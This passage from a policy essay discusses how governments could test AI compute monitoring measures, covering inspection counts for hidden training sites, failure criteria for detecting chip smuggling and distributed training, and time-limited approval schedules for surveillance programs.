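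Simulation lets researchers study situations that nobody could stage. CSET, for example, simulated 10 million scenarios for chip tracking. Parshall calculated how many random inspections would give a 95% chance of finding at least one site in a hidden network within two years. In the main calculation, each site is hidden behind the electricity meter of a business that uses at least five times as much power as the site.

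| Size of hidden run | Number of 16-chip sites | Inspections per year | If sites can hide in much larger businesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 13 | 24,112 | 39,966 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 131 | 2,649 | 6,748 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 1,313 | 267 | 804 |

For comparison, the US workplace safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year. Parshall concludes that the task is manageable, but the last column shows how much the answer depends on one assumption about where evaders hide. The figures in the first three columns also depend on inspectors always recognising a hidden site when they visit one. For a run of 10^26 FLOP, inspectors would visit about 5,300 businesses over two years and find about three sites. If there were no hidden run, they would inspect 5,300 innocent businesses and find nothing. Parshall leaves privacy out of the calculation, so a court would still have to weigh the harm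 to privacy.

Power companies' records can narrow the search, but using them also intrudes on customers' privacy. Sacramento's electricity company gave police lists of customers who used more than 3.8 kilowatts on average, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, has sued. Measuring the load on a shared power line first would reveal less about each customer than reading every meter.

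The most important evidence for necessity is a comparison with ordinary investigation, which none of the technical studies provides. A government could set up two teams and hide the same test runs from both. One team would have monitoring data, and the other would have only tips, customs records, financial records and the power to inspect. The difference between their results would estimate the share of runs that can be found only with monitoring. The experiment would be imperfect because the test cannot easily imitate a disgruntled employee who decides to talk. Baker and colleagues think that whistleblower programs and interviews need relatively little preparation but that their effectiveness is unclear. Leaving them out of the comparison would exaggerate what monitoring adds.

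### Failure criteria for the three evasion routes

These tests can settle an argument only if the government says beforehand what result would count as failure. Koopmanschap and Barten propose part of what is needed, an "enforcement breaking point", which they define as the compute threshold at which a policy stops working. They apply the idea to satellite images, citing evidence that a classifier found every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but missed all four smaller ones. A government relying on satellites should therefore expect them to fail once a dangerous model needs fewer than about 10,000 H100s.

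The criteria in the next table go further than anything in these sources. The numbers are suggestions, and a legislature could reasonably choose others, as long as it did so before seeing the results.

| Evasion route | Test | Monitoring fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Chip smuggling | Exporters and buyers secretly agree to redirect 60 test shipments | Location checks flag fewer than 54 within 30 days, or no alert in two years starts a case that officials did not already suspect |
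| Distributed training | An independent team spreads test runs over small sites and several cloud providers | Monitoring finds fewer than half before they finish, or none that a team using ordinary methods misses |
| Efficiency gains | Evaluators test new models every six months for a named dangerous ability | More than a quarter of the models with that ability used less compute than the threshold |

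The pass mark of 54 out of 60 makes it unlikely that a weak system would pass by luck. A system that detected only 80% of redirected shipments would reach 54 about 3% of the time, so a pass is good evidence that its true detection rate is higher. Smuggling has a second condition because a system can pass every planted test and still give investigators no new information.

For distributed training, the test sites should match the hardest case Rahman simulated, with 16 H100s per site and an internet connection of 100 megabits a second. Some tests should also divide one run among several cloud providers, because Kryś and colleagues expect this to be hard to detect unless the providers share information. If a pilot with shared information did no better than one without it, the government would have no reason to demand that providers share. No team could afford to stage a full run of 10^26 FLOP,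 so the tests would show only whether monitoring can find individual sites. Officials would have to calculate the chance of finding a whole network.

Efficiency gains need a different kind of test because they don't involve developers hiding anything. The criterion in the table suits a government that wants to know about every model with a dangerous ability, and it would show when the threshold had become too outdated for that purpose. A government that wants only early warning should check whether the ability first appears in a model above the threshold. If it first appears in a smaller model, the system has failed to give early warning.

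A failed test does not have to end a program immediately. If location checks missed shipments because of a software fault, the government could fix the fault and repeat the test with new shipments. But it should announce in advance how many repeats it will allow, since a system tested enough times will eventually pass by luck.

### Can anyone prove a measure before using it?

Supporters of monitoring can object, with some justification, that these demands are impossible to meet because a measure has no results until it operates. No advance test can show how many people a law will deter or how evaders will adapt over several years. Anderson's "not yet proven" verdict on bulk hacking in Britain reflected the same difficulty. But a government can first measure detection rates, false alarms and costs on a small scale. If it has not tried to, it cannot blame its lack of evidence on the measure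 being new.

Opponents worry about the reverse, that a pilot will become permanent. Once a government has built a registry and hired people to run it, ending it means giving up a tool officials have learned to use. The EU's temporary message-scanning law came back into force after two inconclusive assessments. Requiring frequent renewal is not enough to prevent this, since the FISA court kept renewing the NSA's telephone program even after the Board's report.

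Both objections point towards provisional approval. A legislature could allow monitoring of a limited group of companies for two years, after which it would expire unless lawmakers voted to keep it. A reviewer outside the agency would measure the baseline, set the tests and publish the results. If the program ended, officials would have to delete the records so that they could not keep the benefits of a failed pilot. The expiry date would do the most to prevent a pilot from becoming permanent by default, because supporters would have to win a vote to continue it.

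The Board proposed that more intrusive programs should need stronger evidence. The burden of proof should arguably also grow over time, though the schedule in the next table does not come from the Board or the technical studies. A lack of results is much stronger evidence against a measure after two years of operation than at the start, because the measure has had opportunities to succeed. The intrusion also grows as records accumulate.

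| Measure | Evidence needed to begin | Evidence needed to continue after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Developer reports | A plausible use for the information | Decisions that officials made because of the reports |
| Chip registry and location checks | A successful pilot with planted test cases | Leads that sellers' records and customs data would not have given |
| Workload classification | An independent adversarial test, and a false-alarm rate from real customers' work | A measured contribution beyond ordinary investigation |
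| Access to customers' data | A specific suspicion, a judge's approval and proof that milder methods are not enough | The same evidence again for each new case |

By this standard, developer reports could begin now. Location checks are nearly ready, because Nvidia already operates a version, but nobody has published a test with planted cases. Workload classification isn't ready. The telemetry study is a good start, but the same researchers designed both the classifier and the disguises, and the classifier would raise more false alarms than investigators could handle unless they looked only at very large jobs. General access to customers' data should not have a pilot, because a trial on innocent customers would expose the information the rule exists to protect.

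In an emergency, a government could skip a stage for a few months if it named the threat and accepted an earlier expiry date. The evidence needed to continue should stay the same, because otherwise officials could avoid the tests by declaring one emergency after another.

The schedule also needs somebody to apply it. Surveillance under Section 702 continued even when the Board was down to one member. A monitoring law could prevent this by requiring a published review from a body with a quorum before each extension. If the government left the body's seats empty, its permission to monitor would expire.
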